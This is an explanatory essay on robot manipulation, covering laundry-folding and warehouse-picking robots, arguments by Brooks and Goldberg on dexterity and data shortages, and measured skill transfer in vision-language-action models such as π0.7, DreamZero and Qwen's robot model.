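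Homes are harder because the clothes, furniture and people vary so much. Japan's Laundroid, an earlier folding machine, never went on sale because it was too expensive and unreliable, according to 中村 (2026) in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか*. Weave Robotics began selling a stationary folding robot, Isaac 0, to Californian households in early 2026 for about $8,000. It takes around two minutes per item, and eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes it as a mix of automation and human oversight. Weave told the press that its robots fold more than 450 kilograms of laundry a week, or about 90 loads of 5 kilograms each, so robots still do very little household folding. A mobile successor, Isaac 1, was due to reach Californian customers in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*.

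### Picking goods from a shelf

Amazon held its first Picking Challenge in Seattle in May 2015 to see whether robots could do the picking that people still did alongside Kiva's carts. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 specified products from the bins of a Kiva shelf. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten, a rate of 30 an hour. It held most of them with a suction cup attached to the hose of an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

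A team from Delft won the 2016 competition with a robot that picked about 100 products an hour and failed about one time in six. A person picks about 400 an hour with few mistakes. In 2017 half the products were new, and teams saw them less than an hour before their run. The Australian winner, Cartman, hung from a frame and moved along straight rails, which is simpler and cheaper than using a jointed arm. The 2017 final combined storing and picking products and was scored in points (272 for Cartman, 235 for the runner-up), so its result can't be compared with the 2016 hourly rate.

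Picking robots entered commercial service sooner than laundry-folding robots did. By early 2020, less than five years after the first contest, a robot running software from the startup Covariant was picking orders for a German electrical wholesaler. It handled about 10,000 kinds of product and made mistakes on fewer than one in a hundred picks. Its job was easier than the contestants' because it took goods from open bins instead of reaching into a crowded shelf.

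Suction explains much of the head start, because a suction cup needs only one reasonably smooth surface and no fingers. Companies have also changed the packaging, which is another case of environmental control. Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that soft shipping packages and the cups that lift them have developed together, so the packages are now easier to grab with suction than by any other method.

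Amazon said in 2022 that its Sparrow robot, which also uses suction, could handle about 65% of the kinds of product the company stocks. In May 2025 it introduced Vulcan, its first robot with a sense of touch, to work in the crowded fabric compartments of its shelves. Vulcan measures how hard it is pushing, so it can slide one product aside to make room for another. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of product types at close to a worker's speed. The two robots do different jobs, so the ten-point difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

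A robot that can pick 75% of products can complete only 42% of orders for three random products without help. People therefore still work in the warehouse, and the robot has to pass the difficult products to them. Picking robots are common in large warehouses but have not generally replaced human pickers, so it is doubtful that they count as widely used.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an Ultra robot running a Physical Intelligence model packaged 165 products an hour in a warehouse with little human help.

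### What image recognition gave to grasping

In 2012 a neural network won the main image recognition contest with errors on 15% of photographs, against 26% for the next best entry. Warehouse robots benefited within a few years. Delft's winning robot of 2016 used this kind of network to find products in a bin. Cartman's vision network had already learned from large collections of ordinary photographs, and that training carried over to recognizing products on a shelf, so the team needed only a handful of new pictures to teach it each unfamiliar one.

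The method carried over to the grasp itself. Ken Goldberg's laboratory at Berkeley used 6.7 million simulated examples to train a network called Dex-Net 2.0. The network estimates whether a given grip will hold from a depth image, which records the distance to each point. In 2017 tests on 40 household objects that were not in its training data, it rated 69 grasps as secure, and only one of them failed.

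But photographs don't show how much an object weighs, how slippery it is or how much it bends. People had already uploaded and labeled millions of pictures, but almost nobody had recorded grasps. Google tried to fill this gap in 2016 by having up to 14 robot arms practice picking up objects for two months. The arms made 800,000 attempts, about two-thirds the number of photographs used in the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, but they learned only one skill with one type of gripper.

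### Why hands lag behind legs

In 2019, the year ANYmal learned to walk in simulation, OpenAI used the same general approach to train a five-fingered hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. After thousands of years of simulated practice, the hand could finish the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the failures came from handling the cube. Walking robots were operating outside the laboratory within two years, but the hand led to no product.

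Contact is the main difference. To hold an object between two fingers without dropping it, each finger must press with a force of at least

weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction).

A 200-gram glass weighs about 2 newtons. To hold it between two fingers when it is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with 2 newtons. If it is wet and soapy, with a coefficient of 0.1, each has to press with 10 newtons, which might break a thin glass. A camera can't reliably tell the two cases apart. Small errors in finger position also matter. If the fingertip and the glass together give by a millimeter under 10 newtons, an error of half a millimeter changes the force by 5 newtons, which is more than each finger needs to hold the dry glass.

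A simulator has to get these quantities right for every object, surface and fingertip. A walking robot, by contrast, presses its feet down with its full weight and can take another step if one slips. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says simulation works fairly well for running and acrobatics but has not worked for useful manual tasks.

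Soft objects add another problem because their shape changes. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a towel modeled as a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200, and each fold hides some of the points from the camera. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) describes how a current model fails at folding towels. The robot may miss its first grasp, or the cloth may slip or wrinkle into a shape that rarely appeared in the training data. The robot then hesitates, stops or leaves the fold unfinished. Small errors also accumulate, because each fold starts from the result of the last one.

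Cloth can be simulated for a narrow purpose. Gobano's robot starts from human demonstrations, practices in simulation and then continues learning on real towels. However, it only has to handle one kind of object, and it can correct the simulator's errors while it works.

Robot hands also have very little sense of touch. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. He adds that no one has built a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

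### Brooks's argument

Figure and Tesla, two American companies that build humanoids, announced in 2025 that they would train their robots largely on video of people doing manual tasks. In an essay that September, Brooks argued that this will not produce dexterity, mainly because the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to teach their robots the wrong thing.

Brooks argues that in speech recognition, image labeling and language models, engineers first put the data into a form suited to human perception or language. He is answering the argument that these three successes of machine learning came from feeding raw data to a large network. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that kept whatever a listener needs. Image networks had a structure modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into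 words and parts of words. Nothing comparable exists for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording it, sending it elsewhere and playing it back.

He illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long.

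He objects that the robots learn policies that react only to current sensor readings. People seem instead to follow a plan made of stages, using touch to adjust each stage as they go. A robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In his January 2026 scorecard, he adds that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He is confident that both claims will hold for at least ten years, but less sure of a further suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should pay for those if humanoids are coming.

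Part of the historical argument is weak. Since 2020 many image networks have dropped most of the structure borrowed from the visual cortex, and with enough data they work at least as well, which suggests the special preparation was partly a substitute for data. His point about missing data is stronger, since no network can learn the friction of a glass from examples that contain no information about it. The match experiment supports both sides. The woman did light the match, and a robot that takes four times as long as a person may still be worth having if it works all night. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

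Brooks also explains why a robot that folds towels perfectly wouldn't contradict his claims about dexterity. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force at the wrist, a grip that only opens and shuts, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimeters. The robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, so it doesn't need a sense of touch.

### The 100,000-year data gap

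Goldberg agrees that data is the obstacle, but he puts a number on it. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large vision-language model. The order of magnitude is easy to check. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, has processed about 11 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, day and night, reading them would take

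11 trillion ÷ 240 ÷ 526,000 minutes per year ≈ 87,000 years.

The largest set of teleoperation data Goldberg knew of contained about one year of robot movement, which many people and robots had recorded in less than a year. At that rate, matching the language data would take 100,000 years. Teleoperation is slow because each hour of work yields only one hour of data. Goldberg doesn't expect video or simulation to fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from it, and simulation is unreliable when a robot touches objects.

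The calculation describes the problem well but is a poor forecast, because it holds the rate of data collection constant. If companies recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. No one knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, though Goldberg thinks it may need more because physical tasks are more complex. The estimate also applies only to a general-purpose robot. A robot that does one task can need much less data, as SpeedFolding showed by learning to fold from 4,300 actions.

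Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs. Engineers use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then collect data while it works. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines had sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. That is far more data than any teleoperation project had, but package sorting is much less varied than housework. Covariant followed a similar path. Sacra's *Deployments Fuel Shared Manipulation Model* reports that Covariant trained its general model on tens of millions of movements by warehouse robots and that grasping improved as the data grew.

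### Gloves, video and practice

Companies have tried three ways around the shortage, and by late 2026 each had some results.

Gloves can record what a person's hand does and feels. In May, Genesis AI (2026) presented a touch-sensitive glove, shaped like its robot hand, that workers can wear to record data while doing their ordinary jobs. The company's video shows the robot cracking an egg with one hand, bundling wires and handling four objects at once. The company says the glove collects data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. It gave no success rates, so the video is evidence that the hand can do these tasks, but not that it can do them reliably. By recording touch, the company also concedes Brooks's main point. Brooks praised a similar device from MIT as a step beyond visual data.

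Video from cameras that people wear is cheaper and has produced a clearer result. 陈 (2026), in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破*, reports a talk by Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics group at the chip company Nvidia. His team's EgoScale project tracked people's wrists and fingers in first-person video, trained a model to predict their movements, and adapted it to a robot. Less than 1% of the training data came from robots. As the video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, each doubling improved performance by about the same amount. If that pattern continued, another gain of the same total size would require expanding the video to 400,000 hours.

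Companies could collect such quantities of data. Spirit AI employs about 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment at home or in factories, according to AsiaOne. If each recorded eight hours a day for 250 days a year, together they would produce 2 million hours of data annually, or about 230 years' worth. At that pace, collecting the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's gap would take less than 450 years, though recordings of a person's movements are less useful for training a robot than recordings of the robot's own.

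The best evidence from real work supports letting robots practice on their own. Physical Intelligence trained a robot on demonstrations, had people correct it, and then let it improve from its own attempts. According to The Robot Report, this doubled the robot's output on tasks that included folding unfamiliar laundry. Data from customers also helped. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave's robots to its general training, missed grasps per load of laundry fell by 42% and human interventions fell by half. Weave's robot then ran on its own 92% of the time at a cleaner's in the San Francisco area.

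A robot can learn through practice only if it is already good enough to put to work and its mistakes do little damage. Laundry suits this kind of learning because a dropped towel doesn't break, whereas a robot learning to handle wine glasses would break many of them.

### Which parts of Brooks's case have weakened

His argument against video has weakened the most. He wrote that visual data alone could not be enough to learn dexterity, and nobody has strictly refuted that, because EgoScale still needed some robot data. But the companies' bet looks much more reasonable if video can supply 99% of the training and robots the rest.

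Brooks's complaint that robots learn only to react to the present moment is also less true than it was. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Gobano's robot checks its own fold and starts again if the result is bad. But neither system adjusts a plan by touch the way Brooks described.

The most direct challenge to Brooks came from a list of chores that his own essay recommends. Holson's list has 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do and that a dexterous humanoid should manage. Three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could do several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with simple two-jaw grippers and no sense of touch. The robots succeeded about half the time on average. They couldn't attempt one of the hardest chores, turning a dress shirt's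 sleeve the right way out, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. So robots can do more without touch than Brooks implied, but not yet reliably enough to be useful.

His claims about human-level hands have held up. Bottle caps are still difficult for robots, and no company has published high success rates over long periods for varied tasks that depend on touch. His forecast for 2036 will be hard to judge because he allows that robots' dexterity may improve a lot and still be pathetic compared with a person's.

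The ten-year wait for a profitable humanoid may depend on what counts as a humanoid. In June 2026, Robot.com began renting out R-noid, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, for folding, picking and packing. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026) calls it a humanoid and promises autonomous work within 8 to 12 weeks of the first visit to a customer. Brooks had predicted that companies would replace the legs with wheels, often keep simple grippers, and still call the robots humanoids.

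## One model for many tasks: how much transfer has been measured

Many laboratories train one neural network on many tasks, such as folding, picking and packing, instead of using a separate program for each. They often use recordings from many robots, and hope that practice at each task improves performance on the others. This approach gives the most direct test of skill transfer, because researchers can train the same network with and without the other tasks and compare the results.

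The first large attempt was Open X-Embodiment, in October 2023. Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than a laboratory's own method when that laboratory had little data. The same model did no better than the methods of laboratories with plenty of data, apparently because the network was too small to fit such varied data.

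A much larger network gave clearer evidence. The researchers asked a Google robot to do things that only a different robot in the pool had practiced, such as putting an apple on a cloth instead of near it. The robot succeeded in 76% of attempts with the larger network, compared with 27% with a model trained only on data from Google's own robot. When the researchers removed the other robot's recordings from the larger network's training data, success fell to 43%. This suggests that one robot's experience improved another's performance, though only on simple movements.

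### How pictures become movements

Most of the later models are vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a network that has learned from web pages to answer questions about pictures. It can recognize a mug or a drawer handle but hasn't learned to control a robot, so they attach a smaller network, called the action expert, to produce movements. In π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, the larger network has about 4 billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million.

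The training data consist mainly of recordings of robots at work, usually with a person controlling them. Each moment of a recording supplies the camera images, the positions of the joints, an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and the movements the robot made next. Training adjusts the network to maximize

average of log *p*(next movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction),

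which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible. π0.7 predicts 50 small steps at a time, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and then the model predicts again from fresh images.

A network that simply gave its best single guess would often fail, because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would run straight into the cup. A technique called flow matching avoids this. For each recorded movement *a*, the training program draws random noise *ε* and blends the two:

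*x* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The action expert receives *x*, *t* and the model's representation of the scene. It learns to output the direction from the noise to the movement by reducing (output − (*a* − *ε*))². In use, it starts from pure noise and moves toward a usable movement in a few steps (five in π0.7). Depending on the starting noise, it can produce the left-hand path or the right-hand one, but seldom the path between them.

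*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds to this recipe by labelling recordings for speed, quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and mistakes. When the model is running, the engineers always ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes, so it can learn from clumsy attempts, and even failures, without copying their faults. The model can also receive a picture, generated by a separate network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

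### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose a robot has learned to fold a red T-shirt in one laboratory. It could then be tested on a new object (a black shirt of another size), in a new place (a stranger's bedroom), or on a new task (folding socks). Its network could also be copied to a new robot, such as a different make of arm. Success with the black shirt is weak evidence that the robot can fold socks, and success with socks is weak evidence that the network will work on a different arm.

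Researchers have to decide what counts as a separate task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by the motion and the type of object together, so the black shirt is a seen task and the socks are an unseen one. A laboratory that counted every new arrangement of objects as a new task could report far more generalization from the same robot.

In some zero-shot tests, only the combination of task and robot is new. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, tested five tasks on an arm called Piper-X and describe the transfer as zero-shot because their model had no demonstrations of those tasks on that arm. But the model had been trained on the five tasks with a sibling arm, Piper, and on other tasks with Piper-X. The description is correct for the pairing of task and robot, but it would mislead anyone who took it to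 mean that the model had no earlier data from Piper-X.

Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. Ai and colleagues deliberately collected no data for some of their test tasks, but they concede that their dataset is so varied that it may include related movements under another label or as an accidental part of another task. They argue that this matters little in practice, since a user who can ask for a new combination of old skills doesn't have to collect data. That is fair for someone buying a robot, but the distinction matters a good deal for a forecast, because a model that recombines what it has seen will stop improving at the limits of its data.

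### Shirts on a heavier robot

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding on a small, light robot with two arms. Ai and colleagues then ran the π0.7 model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial arms, mounted at the sides of the table. The model had controlled UR5e arms in other tasks, but the company had no recordings of them folding laundry. π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of trials.

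For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced robot operators to do the same by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, including a great deal on the small one, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and completed 90.9% of the steps on average against the model's 85.6%. (Thirty attempts can't produce exactly 80.6%, so the real count was probably slightly different.)

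The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the robot is as good as an expert. With about 30 attempts, an 80% score is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 63% and 90%. The shirt started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to untangle it, which was the slow part for earlier folding robots. The operators were using unfamiliar arms and would probably have improved after an hour of practice.

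The way the robot folded is perhaps better evidence of transfer than the score, because the model did more than replay recorded motions on a larger machine. On the small robot, people usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits arms of that shape. In another test, the small robot had needed one arm to hold a bag open while the other put a shirt in. A single UR5e arm, with its longer reach, lifted the shirt and dropped it into the bag.

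The strict test of skill transfer would compare π0.7 with a copy that had never seen the small robot fold. Ai and colleagues don't report that comparison for the shirts, but it is hard to see how such a copy could have learned to fold at all. The comparison with the company's older models is more useful. They transferred simple tasks nearly as well as π0.7 when the two robots were similar, but fell behind as the robots became less alike.

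### Coaching a robot through a new task

π0.7 could do some short jobs that nobody had collected data for, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker. Longer jobs were different. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes up to five minutes and several stages, and the robot could not do it from a single instruction.

The robot could do the task when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer. The company had no recordings of its own robots doing this task, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other laboratories. Ai and colleagues then used the spoken steps from these sessions, without recording any new arm movements, to train a second network that watches the scene and gives the next instruction in the person's place. On five tasks,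 the robot did roughly as well with this network as with a human coach.

Coaching works only if the model follows instructions, and many robot models don't. If every recording of a messy table ends with trash in the bin and dishes in the tub, a model can learn to do that regardless of its instructions. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking for the reverse, with dishes in the trash and trash in the tub. Their earlier models did badly, and π0.7 did much better. It also needed the generated pictures of the goal to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task that the training data showed only in reverse.

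This is real skill transfer from old tasks to a new one, but the coach can only recombine movements that the model already makes. If a job needs a movement that appears nowhere in the data, verbal instructions won't teach the model to make it.

### Learning by watching

Video might be a cheaper source of new movements than remote control. DreamZero, a model from Ye and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, starts from a network that generates video instead of one that answers questions about pictures. Given an instruction, it predicts both the next second or two of video and the movements that would produce it. The researchers call this a world action model. They reason that a network that can predict how a shoelace will move has already learned a good part of how to untie one.

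DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of recordings from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, and then tested on ten tasks absent from those recordings, including ironing and untying shoelaces. It completed 39.5% of the work on average. The best conventional vision-language-action model in the comparison completed 16.3%, even though it had also been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots.

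Next they added video of nine of those tasks, leaving out one that their second robot, YAM, couldn't do. One set of videos showed YAM for 20 minutes in total, and the other showed people for 12 minutes. The videos included no data on joint movements, so DreamZero could learn from them only what the tasks should look like.

| Training | Work completed on the nine tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
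| AgiBot data only | 38.3% | 7.6 points |
| With 20 minutes of YAM video | 55.4% | 9.5 points |
| With 12 minutes of human video | 54.3% | 10.4 points |

After this step the model had watched eight examples of each of the nine tasks, so they were no longer unseen in the ordinary sense. The gains are also uncertain. If the measurements are independent, the 17-point improvement from robot video has a standard error of about 12 points, and luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The result from human video points the same way, but it uses the same baseline, so it adds less confirmation than a separate experiment would. Ye and colleagues also trained the two improved versions for longer than the original, and report no version that had the extra training without the videos.

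The scores also need care because they measure progress, so a robot that picks up the iron and then stops earns partial credit. In a separate test on a single Franka arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unseen tasks but finished only 22.5% of them. The rival models earned some of their points by grabbing whatever object was nearby, regardless of the instruction.

Other groups have also found that robots can learn from human video under certain conditions. Physical Intelligence compared how its models represent people and robots internally. In a model with little earlier training, recordings of human hands and of robot grippers produced quite different patterns of activity. In a model trained on a large variety of robot tasks, the patterns largely overlapped, though the human videos were the same. If this is the mechanism, video of people becomes useful only after a company has collected a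 lot of robot data, and a laboratory that tried it too early would have concluded that it didn't work.

In *Project Go-Big*, Figure claims that its humanoids learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Navigation is much less demanding than handling objects, because an error of a few centimeters seldom matters. *KITE* (2026) reports a small test with a robot hand that learned from human demonstrations to press keyboard keys and pump bottles. The hand succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the keys and six of ten with the bottles.

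### Changing the robot

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a stricter test of transfer between robots. The team trained its model further on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot, the CobotMagic, and only 130 from another, made by ARX. It then tested the ARX robot on four tasks that were not in the ARX demonstrations: stacking plates, stacking blocks, putting fruit on a pink plate and collecting paper balls in a bucket. The CobotMagic demonstrations included related tasks but not these four. The ARX robot succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, or 55%.

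Two stripped-down versions of the same model scored 7.5% and 12.5%. All three versions had the CobotMagic data, so the comparison measures how much the format of the data matters, not how much the data helped. One robot may record a movement as six joint angles and another as seven, so the same visible motion looks like unrelated lists of numbers. The Qwen team gave every kind of arm, hand and gripper a fixed place in a list of 80 numbers, and described each movement as it appears from the camera, for example as a shift to the left in the picture. The version that scored 7.5% lacked the common list, and the one that scored 12.5% had the list but not the camera-based description.

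With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 40% to 69%, but the difference from the stripped-down versions is too large to be due to chance.

The Qwen team's simulated tests were less encouraging. The team trained its model further on one robot, then ran it on three others in scenes with changed lighting and clutter. Success was 42.9% on a similar arm from ARX, 22.8% on a UR5 and 5.9% on a Franka, which has seven joints instead of six. The average was 23.9%, compared with 9.2% for the best setting of π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. The Franka result was the lowest even though the team's earlier training data included hundreds of hours from that arm. Adapting the model to one robot may have weakened what it had learned about the others.

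Lin and colleagues at Horizon Robotics in China approached the same problem by giving their model a description of each robot's joints and dimensions. In the transfer from Piper to Piper-X, it completed 63.28% of the work on the five tasks, compared with 27.64% for π0 and 17.44% for π0.5. The new model's results ranged from 38% for putting an object in a bag to 91.5% for filling a basket. The older models were not told directly which arm they were controlling, and the two arms have identical sensors, so part of the gap is due more to missing information than to a lack of skill.

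Tests on robots that a model has never controlled are mostly run in simulation. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), general-purpose models scored close to zero on five unfamiliar arms, and the best earlier method designed for the purpose reached 33%. A new method reached 80.2% by giving the network object positions and task constraints but no information about joints. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success over ten unfamiliar robots, against 7.1% for the best alternative. Its success rate was about 61% on the groups of tasks that vary the layout or the objects, but 15% on those that vary the goal and 18% on long sequences.

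A model can also transfer well to one robot and badly to another. In *PointPilot* (2026), an existing model called X-VLA lifted a roller in all 100 trials on the robot it was trained on, in 79 on an ARX arm and in 21 on a Piper. PointPilot's own model predicts how the object should move, and a separate program calculates the joint movements. Its success rate fell much less, from 98 trials on the original robot to 85 on the ARX and 79 on the Piper.

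Researchers don't agree on what blocks transfer. The Qwen team blames the way robots record movements, and its camera-based description raised success on the UR5 more than fivefold. Ai and colleagues tried a similar change with their own older models, commanding the position of the gripper instead of the joints, and found no clear benefit. *Cloak* (2026) attributes most of the difficulty to appearance. A model that has always seen one gripper in its camera image performs poorly when it sees a different one, and hiding the gripper from the model helped more than refining the controls. These explanations are compatible, since different pairs of robots differ in different ways. In most of the successful methods, skill transferred because engineers had carefully removed whatever was peculiar to one robot from the data before training the network.

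### Three chores in thirty homes

Figure tested its latest model, Helix 2.5, on familiar chores in new places. Gulf News reports that the company sent a humanoid into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were absent from its training data, without adjusting the system from one home to the next. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. These are long jobs that involve walking as well as handling objects.

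The robot completed whole chores 56% of the time. A comparable model that hadn't first been trained on recordings of human behavior did so 9% of the time. Among the company results, this comes closest to the comparison needed to measure skill transfer, because the main difference between the two models was the human data. Gulf News doesn't report the number of attempts. If the robot tried each chore once in each home, there were 90 attempts, and the 56% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. The gap between 9% and 56% would still be far too large to be due to chance.

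A household wants several chores done, though. As with the eight tasks in Pomona, the chances multiply if failures are independent. For five chores at 56% each, the chance of completing them all is

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.055,

or about one day in 18. To finish all five on nine days out of ten, the robot would have to succeed at each chore 97.9% of the time. It would have to fail on 2.1% of chores instead of 44%, which is about 21 times less often.

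The chance of completing all five chores is probably higher than 5.5%, because failures are unlikely to be fully independent. A dark room or a low bed would spoil several chores in the same home, while in an easy home every chore might go well. Retrying would also help. If the robot noticed every failure, had done no damage, and could start again once with the same chance of success, each chore would succeed 81% of the time and all five would succeed 34% of the time.

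### When more data does not help

Adding tasks can leave a model no better, or make it worse. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving as the data grew, but those trained without the labels could get worse because they learned to imitate the slow and clumsy attempts along with the good ones.

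The Qwen team found similar interference between robots. It trained models on 1% to 100% of its data and measured how well each predicted movements in 154 tasks excluded from training. With a common format, the error fell steadily as the data grew, but without one it was much larger and changed erratically.

Extra training on a few tasks can also make a general model worse at them. Lin and colleagues built a version of HoloBrain that chooses movements from a fixed set of codes. Before the extra training, it completed 87.76% of the work on seven tasks. After training on 200 demonstrations of each task, it completed 69.74%. On one task, placing an empty cup, its score fell from 91% to 37.5%. Another version, which outputs continuous movements, improved from 79.65% to 94.52% after training on the same demonstrations. Lin and colleagues have not yet explained the difference.

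Variety in training data seems to matter more than quantity. Ye and colleagues trained their model, DreamZero, on either 500 hours of varied recordings or 500 hours in which operators repeated 70 tasks many times. On simple pick-and-place tasks, it made 50% progress after the varied data and 33% after the repetitive data. Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the training data for one model and a random fifth for another. The first model did clearly worse on new tasks.

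Some tests can't detect transfer even when it happens. LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, draws its training and test tasks from the same scenes. Qwen's model, which had earlier training on 38,100 hours of robot and human data, scored 99.1% there, and an identical network without that training scored 98.2%. In a different simulator, the team trained both models on clean scenes, then tested them with the background, lighting, clutter and table height all changed. The model with earlier training succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the other.

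### Tests by outsiders, and one careful test from inside

Most of these figures come from the organization that built the model. Scores also vary widely with the choice of test. π0.5, which several rivals have used for comparison, completed 86% of the work on Lin and colleagues' seven tasks after extra training. It succeeded in 43% of attempts on seven tasks that the Qwen team chose. On RoboChallenge, an outside benchmark that runs submitted models on real robots, the version that handles many tasks succeeded in fewer than 18% of attempts.

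RoboChallenge has 30 tabletop tasks on four kinds of robot and supplies demonstrations of all of them, so it measures how well one model can learn many tasks, not whether it can do new ones. The Qwen team entered anonymously in the category for general models and took first place with 45%. Its model plugged in a network cable in 30% of attempts, more than any other general model, but never opened a drawer on the ARX robot, a task the runner-up completed in 90% of attempts.

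In RoboArena, which a group of universities started in 2025, evaluators at seven institutions make up their own tasks and scenes. They run two models on each task without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The first round used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven models. Since nobody knows the tasks in advance, a company can't prepare for them. The ranking indicates which models are better, but not how often any of them would finish a task.

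The most careful study of whether training on extra tasks helps came from the Toyota Research Institute, also in 2025. Its researchers trained general models, which they call large behavior models, on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with models trained on single tasks. They ran about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, and the people running the real trials did not know which model they were testing. After some further training on a given task, the general models usually did better than the single-task models. They also needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Without that further training, the results were mixed. Performance improved gradually as the researchers added data.

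This result is more modest than the companies' best demonstrations, though the study is also older than π0.7 and Helix 2.5. A factor of three to five is valuable because it cuts a month of recording to about a week, but it doesn't remove the need to record.

### What a new skill costs in data

A company pays once for broad training, then again for each new task, place or robot. The second cost has become small, as long as partial success is enough.

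| What is new | Extra data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home, with familiar chores | None from the home | 56% of whole chores | Figure, via Gulf News |
| The pairing of a known task and a known robot | None | 80% success at folding a shirt | Ai and colleagues |
| A similar pairing, on a sibling arm | None | 63% of the work | Lin and colleagues |
| A long kitchen task | A person's spoken instructions | About as good alone as with a coach | Ai and colleagues |
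| Nine tasks shown only on video | 12 to 20 minutes in total | 54% to 55% of the work | Ye and colleagues |
| A humanoid absent from the earlier training | A limited set of demonstrations | 70% of the work | Lin and colleagues |
| Nothing, but seven tasks done more reliably | 200 demonstrations per task | From 80% to 95% of the work | Lin and colleagues |

The humanoid's average combines task scores ranging from 28%, for handing a bag of clothes to a person, to 100%, for putting a bag on a table and walking back. A separate controller moved the robot's legs and kept it balanced, so the general model didn't have to learn to walk. Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to the YAM robot with only 30 minutes of recordings. It could then handle unfamiliar objects, such as teddy bears and pumpkins, but the researchers give no success rate.

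Reliability is much harder to achieve than a first success. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ye and colleagues recorded 33 hours of a single task, folding shirts that already lay flat, to specialize DreamZero in it. Lin and colleagues used 2 to 40 hours of data per task for a broader set of tasks, with the most for the hardest.

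The broad training takes the most data. DreamZero used 500 hours, equal to three weeks of continuous recording, but it also built on a video network that had already learned from the web. HoloBrain used about 10,000 hours, of which 5,700 came from real robots. Almost two-thirds of Qwen's 38,100 hours were synthetic. The team took 1,933 hours of video of people, erased their arms and drew in the arms of 15 robots making the same movements.

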